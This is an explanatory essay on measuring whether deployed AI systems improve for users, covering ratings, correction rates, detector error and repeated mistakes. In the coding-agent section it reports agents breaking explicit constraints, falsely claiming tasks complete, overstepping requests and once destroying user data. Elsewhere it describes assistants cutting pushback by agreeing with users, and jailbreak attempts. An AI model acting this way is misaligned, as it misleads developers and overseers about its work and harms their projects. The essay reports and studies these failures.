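# Measuring whether a deployed AI system improves for its users: corrections, ratings, task success, engagement and repeated mistakes

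## What user feedback is supposed to show

Many companies and universities that run AI systems record how people respond to them. They record whether users correct the system, how they rate its answers, whether they finish a task or give up on it, and whether they come back the next day. A feedback signal is any such response that an operator records and treats as evidence of how well the system did. When a signal moves in the right direction over weeks or months, operators often conclude that the system has improved for its users. That inference has several steps and can fail at any of them.

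### A tutor, a recommender and an assistant

An introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, with about 1,000 students a semester, uses an automatic tutor built on GPT-4, a large language model. Whenever a student's code fails a test, the tutor writes a comment on it. The student then submits a new version and can rate the comment on a five-point scale from misleading to helpful. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 10,235 of these submissions from two semesters, each with a different version of the tutor. They use the ratings to check how students experienced the comments. They do not claim that a high rating reflects learning, although whoever runs such a course would like to conclude that students learn more with the newer version.

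A recommender chooses items for people who mostly have not asked for anything in particular. Users of Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, provide feedback through likes, shares and watch time, from which Meta would like to conclude that the videos match what people care about. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes how the company checked this. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, it asked users a single question in the feed, which was how well the video matched their interests on a scale from 1 to 5.

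Users of a general assistant such as ChatGPT give feedback through follow-up messages, thumbs up or down, and whether they return. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published some months after it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too agreeable, OpenAI describes the preferred outcome as users leaving "having done what you came for". It interprets less time in the product as often a good sign, and frequent return as a good sign too. Both interpretations are plausible, but the log can't confirm them because it records only times and dates.

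### Why operators rely on these records

The records take little effort to collect, since people produce them through ordinary use. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) write that behavioural data is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than survey answers or labels from paid raters. The records also come from people's real tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, make this argument for Composer, a coding model in the code editor Cursor. They write that a developer can simulate a coding model's computer fairly well, but the person directing the model is much harder to simulate, and modelling that person introduces errors.

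Users also run into failures that fixed tests miss. In March and April 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, made it worse for some users. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second had a bug: after a session had been idle for over an hour, the software deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn. The third was an instruction to the model to keep its text short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither staff use of the product nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems at first, and Anthropic credits users' reports with letting it find and fix them. A wider set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop from the length instruction, so the right fixed test could catch that fault. In early March, though, Anthropic found the user reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

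There is also some evidence that a model's general progress is only loosely related to what users notice. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had models answer 4,900 requests for which a real user had given an earlier reply negative feedback. They scored the new answers with a model trained on users' likes and dislikes. Newer models tended to score higher, but the rank correlation between release date and score was 0.52 across 16 models (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.85).

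### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating. Implicit feedback is what an observer infers from the user's behaviour, such as rephrasing a request, leaving or returning. Writers draw the line in different places. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which looks for feedback in public chat logs, classes even a typed "Great job!" as implicit, although it is plainly a judgement.

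Explicit feedback is easier to interpret than implicit feedback but far rarer. In 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, Hong and colleagues found 65 presses of the dislike button, about one for every 600 sessions. The same sessions held 10,337 cases in which a user repeated a request, 4,773 in which a user rephrased one, and 199 written complaints. They attribute the rarity of dislikes to the fact that pressing the button does almost nothing to help with the user's task. The meaning of the repeats is less certain. Software flagged them by similarity of wording, and a language model checked the matches. Hong and colleagues treat them as dissatisfaction, but someone who liked a poem may also repeat the request to get another. They warn that sharing is similarly ambiguous, since a user may share an answer because it was good or to complain about it.

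### Proxy, validity, reliability and selection bias

Either kind of signal is a proxy, a measurable substitute for something that matters but cannot be observed directly. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats the value of a post to a Twitter user as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values the post and 0 if not. It tries to estimate P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user values the post given their clicks, replies and other actions on it. Clicks and replies alone cannot yield this probability, because V never appears in the data. The paper therefore uses one behaviour as an anchor, assuming that a user who presses "See less often" on a post almost certainly does not value it. With further assumptions about how common valuable posts are and how the behaviours depend on one another, the model can estimate how much evidence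 the other behaviours provide. It found a retweet to be stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply stronger than a click. Anyone who treats a rise in clicks as a rise in value makes a similar assumption, usually without stating it.

Validity is the degree to which a signal tracks what it is meant to measure. For example, in Meta's survey, viewers said that only 48.3% of the videos the company's earlier rules had identified as matching their interests actually did. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. The survey answer is also a proxy, since it records what someone thinks of a video just after seeing it. Validity can also differ between groups of users. Stray and colleagues note that a measure based on time spent on a page will make older people who read more slowly look more satisfied than they are.

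Reliability is whether the measurement would come out the same again, with another judge, on another day, or with the question in other words. In chat logs somebody has to decide whether "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" is a complaint about the plot or simply the next request. Two of the three authors labelled about 54 conversations independently, and Liu and colleagues report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

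κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 85% of turns and chance would give 50% agreement, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Liu and colleagues also obtained 0.70 for whether a turn contained feedback, but 0.60 for the exact type of feedback. Many operators now use a language model for this labelling. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) found that such labels cannot be assumed to be reliable in interpretive tasks of this kind, and treats reliability as a necessary condition for interpreting them. Reliability is not sufficient, because a measure can be consistent and still mislead, as the reading time of slow readers could.

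Selection bias occurs when recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones. Suppose 700 of 1,000 conversations satisfy the user. If 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, the operator receives 14 good ratings and 30 bad ones, and measures 32% approval when the true figure is 70%. Now suppose the system stays the same, but a new layout makes the rating button easier to find. If 6% of satisfied users now leave a rating and the share of dissatisfied users who do so stays at 10%, measured approval rises to 42 out of 72, or 58%.

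The mix of users who give feedback does change. At Berkeley, students rated about 30% of the sampled submissions under the first tutor and 41% under the second, so the two sets of ratings come from groups with different makeups. In *UXBench Pro*, Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a month of likes and dislikes to classify users as silent, light, critical, lenient or expressive, and most were silent or light. Meta tries to correct for differences in who responds by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people its survey under-represents.

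### Three targets

Even a valid, reliable and unbiased signal has to measure a particular kind of improvement. A system can get better at predicting what a user will do or feel next, at doing what the user asked, or at serving the user's considered interests. Those interests are what users would want for themselves on reflection and with the relevant facts, rather than what they approve of in the moment.

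The philosopher Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes an agent that follows instructions from one that carries out intentions, and adds that even clearly expressed intentions may be faulty. Another goal on Gabriel's list is the closest to considered interests. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) words it as doing what I would want "if I were rational and informed". On this view, people's choices still count as evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for values without being the target.

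A system can correctly predict what a user will do without following the user's requests or giving them anything of value. For example, a recommender might forecast that a user who pressed "See less often" on political quarrels will still reply to the next one. It shows the post, and the user replies angrily. The forecast was correct, but the system went against the user's request, and the user got nothing of value from the exchange. Milli and colleagues name anger and temptation among the reasons people engage with things they do not value, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point about clicks in general. Of these three targets, prediction is also the only one an operator can check from its own logs, by comparing the forecast with what the user then did.

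*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a request carried out to no good purpose. One instructor wanted a course chatbot to hold back and rewrote its instructions several times, but it kept answering the discussion questions. Students who typed in those questions got what they asked for, and the chatbot didn't need to predict their behaviour to provide it. If the questions were meant to make students think, the answers defeated that purpose.

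The trial as a whole comes close to the opposite case. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 55 classes, with 7,200 students in total, to start using AI tools designed by their instructors either at once or a term later. They measured learning by examinations without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision. Most instructors had their tools require an attempt and an explanation before giving an answer. Such a tool refuses the request as the student put it, and it can do this without predicting anything about the student. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the class-level analysis and 0.32 in the student-level one, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 60th or 63rd percentile if scores follow a bell curve. Student engagement, measured from attendance, homework and activity records, did not detectably change, and neither did satisfaction in course evaluations,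 though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest rise or fall in either. Someone watching only those two measures would have missed the improvement. The trial was too small to tell which designs produced the gain. An examination score is also a proxy, though it is probably closer than a course rating to a student's considered interests in taking a course.

### From a better signal to a better system

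Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of an update to Composer, in which some users got the new version and others the old one. Edits by the new version stayed in users' code more often (up 2.28%), and users sent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages (down 3.13%). Jackson and colleagues call this an improvement. Anyone who concludes from figures like these that a system serves its users better must accept five premises.

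1. The record of the signal is free of bias. The users and sessions in it represent the rest, and the method of recording works equally well before and after the change.
2. The change in the signal comes from the system, and not from a change in who uses it or in the tasks they bring.
3. The changed behaviour does more of what users ask. For Composer, this means that fewer dissatisfied messages reflect more requests carried out properly.
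4. What users ask matches their considered interests. A programmer who asks for a quick fix is in fact better off with one.
5. The system did not itself shift what users want. Stray and colleagues describe the corresponding worry about recommenders, which might change people's preferences in ways that raise engagement and harm something else they value.

Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. To conclude that the update reduced dissatisfied messages, Jackson and colleagues need the premises that the record is unbiased and that the system caused the change. To conclude that Composer now carries out more of what programmers request, they also need the premise that the messages reflect whether requests were carried out. The conclusion that users are better off needs all five premises, and it is the one operators tend to want. OpenAI writes of helping people "thrive", and Meta writes of what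 people "genuinely care about".

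## Corrections and what a falling correction rate means

Jackson and colleagues report a drop in dissatisfied messages for Composer, which is a fall in a correction rate. A correction is a user's message or edit indicating that the system's last output was wrong or unwanted, even if it doesn't say what would be right. The correction rate is the number of corrections divided by the number of turns, tasks or sessions in which the user could have made one. The rate is hard to interpret without its unit, because a user who objects once in a ten-turn session produces a rate of 10% per turn and 100% per session.

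### Telling corrections from other messages

Most of what users write after their first message is ordinary back-and-forth. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 multi-turn conversations from one week in January 2026, and in 85.7% of them the user built on or refined earlier answers. Counting every such message as a complaint would suggest that the assistant nearly always fails.

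When a user asks for something new, the request can also be a sign that the last answer was incomplete. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a user who told a chatbot "I am interested to know how you work" and got a general description of language models. The user then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The language model used to find feedback in the chats labelled this a sign of an incomplete answer. The human annotator had treated it as a new request, but the paper accepts the model's label as reasonable.

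A change of mind can look like a correction. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The log is the same whether the user decided this after reading the recipe or wanted it all along and forgot to say so. To find out how much negative feedback is specific to one person in this way, they had a language model judge whether each comment held a lesson for everyone who asks the same question. The model judged that 47.9% did, and a human checker agreed with 86.1% of the judgments in a sample.

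A user's clarification of a vague prompt is even harder to classify, because both the user and the system contributed to the error. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, quote a developer who asked a coding agent "could we paginate?" The agent built a page that loads more items as the reader scrolls. The developer then asked, "how do i navigate to the next page!?" Tang and colleagues classify this as the agent misreading the developer and attribute it to the vague instruction.

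Whether to count such cases depends on what the operator wants to know. A system that predicted its users well would have guessed that this developer wanted page buttons, and perhaps that this cook was vegan. But if the operator only wants to know whether the system does what users ask, the vegan remark is not evidence of failure.

### Feedback in public chat logs

Most research on chat logs sorts feedback into the five categories that Don-Yehiya and colleagues set out in 2024. The counts below come from 223 conversations that one of those researchers labelled by hand. The conversations are from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models.

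| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Pointing out an error and giving the fix | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error without the fix | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The correction rate depends heavily on which categories you count. Messages that plainly point out an error come to 14 per 100 conversations. Adding rephrased requests gives 30, and adding requests for clarification gives 41. Liu and colleagues use the same categories and treat the first four as negative feedback, which is the broadest of these definitions. Under their labelling instructions, "By house, I mean apartments, not condo" counts as feedback, so they also include clarifications of vague prompts.

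In one study, researchers labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations. Of these, 75 came from LMSYS, where people mostly try out and compare models, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. Two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.74 on whether a turn contained praise, negative feedback or neither. More than half of the later turns contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. That share probably overstates how often answers fail, because satisfied users often end the conversation and leave no later turn to label.

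Liu and colleagues also looked for causes of negative feedback other than bad answers. They ruled out refusals, which made up under 3% of responses and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere. Prompt quality mattered in one of the two collections. LMSYS prompts that led to negative feedback averaged 0.23 on a rubric from 0 to 1, against 0.31 for random prompts, while WildChat showed no difference. Some corrections in LMSYS may therefore reflect how people wrote their prompts.

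Praise did not reliably indicate a good answer. Many of the LMSYS prompts that led to praise were attempts at jailbreaking, or getting a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. Users praised the model for complying, partly to encourage it to go further. A net score of corrections minus praise would therefore improve when the model complied.

If a correction contains information about a fault, a model that reads it should be able to write a better answer. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback, once from the request alone and once with the feedback as well. They then trained two other models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, using the feedback raised the score of one of them, Vicuna-7B, from 6.38 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more demanding requests,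 its score fell from 28.0 to 23.4.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues replied in 2026 that the scoring was at fault. They planted known errors in good answers and had models repair them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback explaining the fix and 86.3% without it. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. For the cases where Gemini removed the error only with feedback, they asked an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers, to choose between the two repairs. It preferred the correct one in only 54.6% of cases. With feedback from real users the figure was 34%, but this is weaker evidence, because human annotators agreed little with the software about which complaints the new answers had met (kappa 0.24). In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) got a clearer gain. They trained a model away from answers that had dissatisfied users, and its WildBench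 score rose from 48.7 to 51.7. Specific corrections do seem to contain information about what went wrong, although the feedback in the planted-error test came from a model with access to the exact location of the error.

### Errors in counting

When a language model flags the corrections, its precision is the share of flagged turns that are real cases, and its recall is the share of real cases that it flags. Together they give the true number:

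real cases = flagged turns × precision / recall

Liu and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o-mini detects feedback in their hand-labelled conversations and found a precision of 61.1% and a recall of 35.9%. At those rates, if it flags 1,000 turns, about 611 of them contain feedback, and the logs contain about 611 / 0.359 ≈ 1,700 such turns in total.

Now suppose recall falls to 30%, which could happen if more users write in a language the detector handles poorly or word their complaints more briefly. The detector now finds about 510 of the same 1,700 cases. If its precision stays at 61.1%, it flags about 836 turns, a fall of 16%. If it still raises 389 false flags, the total is about 900, a fall of 10%. Either way, the chart shows an improvement even though users are correcting the system as often as before.

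The detector is also weaker than a precision of 61.1% suggests. In that test 67% of the turns contained feedback, so flagging turns at random would have given higher precision. In another test the detector also had to tell praise from complaint. The scores imply that about 25% of the turns in that test were negative, and 30% of the turns it flagged as negative were. The 67% and 25% shares are hard to reconcile, since both tests used the densely labelled conversations.

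GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer models produce far fewer false positives. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used GPT-6.1 Sol to find pushback in WildChat, and human annotators had given negative labels to 88% of the turns it flagged. But the model found only about 45% of the disagreements in a public set, so undercounting remains a problem.

Changing the detector can move the rate more than any change in the product. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) used another model, Mixtral, with a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. Given 1,000 real cases, Mixtral would flag about 1,350 turns and GPT-4o-mini about 590. This comparison is rough because the two were tested on different conversations, but switching from Mixtral to GPT-4o-mini could cut the count by more than half with no change in the product. Operators can guard against this by rerunning one fixed detector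 over the old logs and having people label a fresh sample in every period.

### Corrections to coding agents

Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions with coding agents from 1,639 software projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. The developers had published the logs themselves. In some sessions the agent worked inside a code editor, and in others the developer ran it from the command line, usually giving it larger pieces of work. Tang and colleagues counted a breakdown only when the agent failed to do what the developer said or meant and the developer pushed back in the chat. They did not consider the developers' interests and values, because chat logs give no reliable evidence of them.

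GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes, each with quotations. In a second pass, the model rejected nearly half of them, typically because the developer had never objected or because the claim rested on events outside the log, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and put the precision at 0.93. They also rated how completely the method had found the real episodes in 30 sessions, and gave it 1.77 out of 2. In a test with a shorter prompt for the second pass, the model kept 74% of the proposed episodes instead of 56%, and 27 of the 30 extra episodes that the researchers checked were false.

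The table gives the share of episodes that took each form. One episode can take several forms, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Form of failure | All | Editor | Command line | Share over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% | rising |
| Misreading what the developer meant | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% | falling |
| Misreporting its own progress | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% | rising |
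| Faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% | falling |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% | falling |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% | falling |
| Malformed commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% | no clear trend |

One example of a broken constraint is an agent marking tasks as done when the developer had reserved that decision. In a typical false progress report, an agent announced that ten out of ten tasks were complete, and the developer replied with an error about a missing database column. In about 90.5% of episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to undo. Eleven episodes did damage that was hard to undo, including one in which an agent's changes destroyed a project's user data.

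Only 9.3% of the episodes had a visible resolution, so it's unknown how most of them ended. Of those resolutions, 91.5% came from the agent fixing the problem after the developer pushed back, 3.0% from the agent correcting itself, and 5.5% from the developer taking over. People report failures more readily than they confirm that a fix worked, so the 9.3% isn't a success rate. General chats are similar. Among about 10,500 conversations with a dissatisfied user, Wang and colleagues found 491 in which a revised answer then satisfied the user.

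The number of episodes per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, by 0.000264 a day on the fitted line, or about 0.12 over the whole period. Some of this decline may come from a shift from editor to command-line sessions. Editor sessions had 0.132 episodes per turn and command-line sessions had 0.051, and the command-line sessions cluster late in the period. If the command line's share of turns grew from 10% to 70% while both rates stayed fixed, the overall rate would fall from 0.124 to 0.075, a drop of 39% without any agent getting better. Even a complete switch to the command line would lower the rate by only 0.081, so the shift probably does not explain the whole decline. Tang and colleagues do not report the overall trend separately for the two settings.

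Broken constraints make up a growing share of failures within both settings. The share of false progress reports also grew in each, but neither increase is statistically significant. A type of failure can grow as a share of episodes while becoming less frequent. For example, if episodes fell from 0.15 to 0.08 per turn while broken constraints rose from 30% to 45% of them, developers would meet 0.036 broken constraints per turn instead of 0.045. Developers are also more likely to complain about a broken rule than about a small bug they can fix themselves, so the shares would shift in the same way if developers silently fixed more bugs.

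Failures also cluster in time. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same project had one with probability 0.519, compared with 0.336 after a session without any. Problems may carry over until somebody deals with the cause, and each form of failure does tend to be followed by the same form, especially malformed commands. But differences between projects could produce almost the same numbers even if the sessions within each project were independent. For example, if half of all projects had an episode in 62% of their sessions and the other half in 20%, the probabilities would be 0.518 and 0.335, because a session with an episode probably comes from the first group. The result therefore does not show that agents repeat mistakes after correction, which would require measuring a recurrence rate.

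### Why a correction rate falls

It helps to write the rate per turn as a sum:

correction rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of turns in which the system makes an error, c is the share of those errors that the user corrects in the chat, and f is the share of error-free turns that the user wrongly corrects. With e at 20%, c at 60% and f at zero, the correction rate is 12%. It falls to 8% if the system improves and e drops to about 13%, but also if the system stays the same and users correct only 40% of its errors.

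If the system has improved, reviewers who don't know which version produced an output should find fewer errors in later outputs than in earlier ones on the same kinds of task. A randomized comparison of the two versions would then show whether the change in the system caused the difference.

Users may instead have given up. In a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, annotators marked 48 errors, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues report only 11 instances of feedback, so users let most of the errors pass. If users had given up, reviewers would find as many errors as before but less feedback on them, and more users would leave after a bad answer or start over in a new chat. A count of corrections within each conversation misses these restarts. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of a year of messages from 36 undergraduates, found that restarting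 is one of the repairs students use when ChatGPT fails them.

Many corrections never reach the chat because users make them elsewhere. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found pushback or interruptions in half of all turns, but developers also deleted about 30% of the lines their coding agents wrote, which they can do without telling the agent. Users discover other faults only after the chat has ended. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a two-week study of eight people, some participants revised their ratings of answers after trying them out, for example by running the code or using the recipe. If the correction rate falls because users are fixing more faults silently, they will be changing or discarding more of the output, whereas they should keep more of it if the system has improved.

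A lack of corrections is especially hard to interpret when the output is polished. Anthropic found that when Claude produced code, documents or other finished work, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Anthropic offers three possible explanations: the work looked finished, precision mattered less in those tasks, or people were checking the work outside the chat. Only the first would mean that users had become less careful.

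Easier tasks lower e even if the system doesn't change, and a change in who uses it can do the same. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of conversations, and text generation rose from 6% to 12%. Most of the change came from new users who differed from earlier ones, and shifts in the whole population were about three times as large as those within individual users. The mix moved towards harder tasks here, but it can also move towards easier ones. Comparing the same users on the same kinds of task over time would show whether corrections still fall without these changes. The paper also found that WildChat over-represents heavy, skilled users, which limits how far its correction rates apply to ordinary users.

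When an agent works for longer between messages, a single correction can cover more faults. Suppose a developer used to guide a task over ten turns and correct one fault in each of two of them. Now the agent does most of the task alone, and the developer writes two messages, one of which lists three faults. Corrections per task have fallen from two to one, but the share of turns containing a correction has risen from 20% to 50%, and faults have risen from two to three. Counting the faults named per task would reveal that increase. This problem already arises in practice, since one turn in a thousand in Baumann and colleagues' logs lasts almost an hour or more.

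A system can also lower f by agreeing with users. Huang took WildChat conversations in which a user had stated a position and the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed it. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. Whether the assistant was right mattered less. After challenges, users pushed back 19% of the time when a language model judged the assistant correct and 24% when it judged the assistant wrong. On these figures, an assistant that went from challenging 40% of such positions to challenging 10% would cut pushback from 13.1% to 9.4% without becoming more accurate. The true effect may be smaller, because Huang selected blunt challenges, and the pushback rate in a random sample of 50 was 8–10%. An operator can check for this effect by computing the correction rate separately for replies that agree with the user and replies that don't.

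### Why a rising rate can be good news

Corrections can become more frequent because users trust a system more. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of an Anthropic study of Claude Code, reports that users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. The experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approving each step. Users who don't approve actions in advance can't block a mistake before it happens, so they have to step in afterwards, and the log records this as an interruption.

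Harder tasks have a similar effect. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists more ambitious assignments, growing trust and a better product among the likely reasons Claude Code has been working on its own for longer stretches. A developer who used to ask for single functions and now asks for whole features may correct the agent more often and still get more done. To check whether the system itself has become worse, an operator can give the old tasks to the new version and see whether it makes more errors on them than the old version did.

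Users may also correct a system more often because they expect it to understand them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found negative feedback more than twice as often in the newer LMSYS chats as in chats with the 2019 chatbot. They suggest that people now expect more of these models and talk to them more naturally.

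## Repeating a mistake after being corrected

A correction rate counts new and repeated mistakes together, so it can't show whether a system learns from its users' corrections. The clustering of failures that Tang and colleagues found across coding sessions can't show this either. To find out, researchers have to track whether a particular mistake recurs after a user corrects it.

A system repeats a mistake when a user or a test has corrected an error, the system later has an opportunity to make that error again, and it does. The researcher's stated criteria determine whether two errors count as the same. Errors that a student keeps making with a tutor need a separate count, since this measure covers only the system's own mistakes.

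### What counts as the same mistake

A narrow standard, which counts only exact repeats, is easier to apply than a broader one. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated home, counts a repeat when an agent opens a drawer it has already found unusable. Opening another drawer of the same type doesn't count, because the agent may remember what it learned but have confused the two drawers.

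The wording of a correction determines which later tasks count as opportunities to repeat the mistake. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a developer who tells a coding agent not to add new dependencies (outside software packages) "in this project". If the agent adds one in a different project the next day, it has not repeated a mistake. If the developer had instead asked it to delete its debug files before finishing, leaving them behind in the other project would be a repeat, because that request isn't limited to one project. A request that begins "for this refactor only" creates no later opportunities.

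Measuring repeated bugs requires deciding how far a correction should carry over to new code. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) treats two security flaws as the same mistake if they belong to the same class in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws. One class, for example, covers programs that let a caller use up memory or other resources without limit. This standard is demanding because a developer who says that one upload form needs a size limit hasn't stated a general rule, although a human colleague would probably infer one. *PRECEPT* also reports results separately for close variants of the corrected task and for unrelated tasks in the same class, so readers can apply the narrower or the broader standard.

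Users also change their preferences. Suppose a user asked for concise answers in March and says in June, "from now on, be more detailed". The system should then give detailed answers in July, and a long one does not repeat the March mistake. If the user had said "be detailed this time", the March preference would still hold in July. An event in the user's life can also imply a new preference before the user mentions it, and *HorizonBench* (2026) tests such cases. Evaluators who score answers against a preference that has since changed will record a repeated mistake when the system has correctly adapted.

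### Recurrence rate and baseline incidence

The recurrence rate is the share of opportunities after a correction on which the system makes the mistake again:

recurrence rate = repeats / opportunities

A low rate may only mean that the mistake was always rare. The baseline incidence rate is how often the system makes the mistake on the same opportunities when nobody has corrected it. The difference between the two measures what the correction achieved:

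benefit of the correction = baseline incidence rate − recurrence rate

Measuring the benefit of correction requires knowing how often an assistant makes the same error without being corrected. Suppose assistant A repeats a corrected error on 10 of 20 opportunities, and assistant B repeats one on 10 of 100. Both have 10 repeats, but A's recurrence rate is 50% and B's is 10%, a fivefold difference. If A and B make their errors at those same rates without any correction, then correction helped neither of them, and the rates differ only because B's error was less common to begin with.

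Small samples can also hide a benefit. With 10 repeats in 20 opportunities, A's true recurrence rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so the rate may have risen or fallen by 20 points without the data showing it.

The error rate before the correction can't serve as the baseline, because users correct the system only after it has failed, which makes that rate 100%. A system that makes an error at random 30% of the time will avoid it on the next occasion with probability 70%, even if it has learned nothing. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), when an agent without stored lessons failed a task and then succeeded on a retry, it succeeded again at the next encounter in 52.4% of cases. With stored lessons, the figure was 76.9%, so roughly half of the repairs might have held without them. An operator can get a proper baseline in a live product by hiding the stored correction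 from the system on a random share of later opportunities.

The count of repeated mistakes can also fall for reasons other than learning. A changed system may no longer reach the stage of a task where the error could occur, or the same fault may produce a different error message. *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (2026), which concerns computer-checked proofs, addresses the first problem by fixing the set of opportunities for error in advance and separately reporting how many the system still reaches. It addresses the second by grouping errors by cause, and reviewers check the grouping without knowing which method produced each error.

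### Having a correction and obeying it

*TellOnce* most directly tests whether agents act on old corrections. Zhou and colleagues started from 32 transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months, each roughly a million tokens long. They found 142 cases where they could pair a correction with behaviour that violated it. They chose 19 tasks from these by hand, keeping only preferences that had repeatedly caused friction, and wrote 29 checks on cleanup, workflow and style. They removed the preference from each task's prompt and built the agents' memories from the other 123 cases.

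Six models then attempted the tasks under five conditions. Mem0, a widely used memory system, stored the old corrections and retrieved up to five memories per task. The last two columns of the table give the same results as a violation rate and as the benefit over having no rules.

| What the agent had | Checks passed | Violations | Benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% | 68.4% | – |
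| Mem0 | 42.5% | 57.5% | 10.9 |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% | 46.0% | 22.4 |
| All rules, as text | 55.0% | 45.0% | 23.4 |
| Relevant rules with checks | 70.1% | 29.9% | 38.5 |

Mem0's low score could come partly from failing to find the right memory. But that can't explain why the agents still violated 45% of the preferences when all the rules were in view. Zhou and colleagues call this the access–compliance gap. Typically the agent acknowledged the correction, or even repeated the rule in its plan, but didn't follow it in the finished work. In other cases it treated the preference as less important than completing the task. Showing the agents only the relevant rules made no difference, so a crowded prompt was probably not the main cause.

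The checks narrowed the gap. A rule such as "remove temporary files before stopping" came with a statement of when it applied and what would count as breaking it, and a checker compared the agent's work against that statement. The rules were also worded in a more structured way, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the checks. The percentages also reflect one person's preferences, because Zhou and colleagues wanted to keep differences between users from affecting the result.

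Their own system, also called TellOnce, builds such rules automatically. A background model looks for corrections in the user's messages, works out their scope and exceptions, and compares them with existing rules. When it can, it prepares a check for the rule and tests that check on examples that follow or break the rule before using it. During later tasks, the system can block an action, comment on a file or prompt the agent to revise its reply.

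To test it, they let three simulated users correct agents during a set of learning tasks, then froze each agent's memory and gave it new tasks with no further corrections. ClawArena's tasks take place in a workspace whose files change over time, and the tasks from MemoryArena involve planning travel. PGMem is the strongest of the competing memory systems. The table gives the share of questions on which the agent violated at least one preference.

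| Test and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
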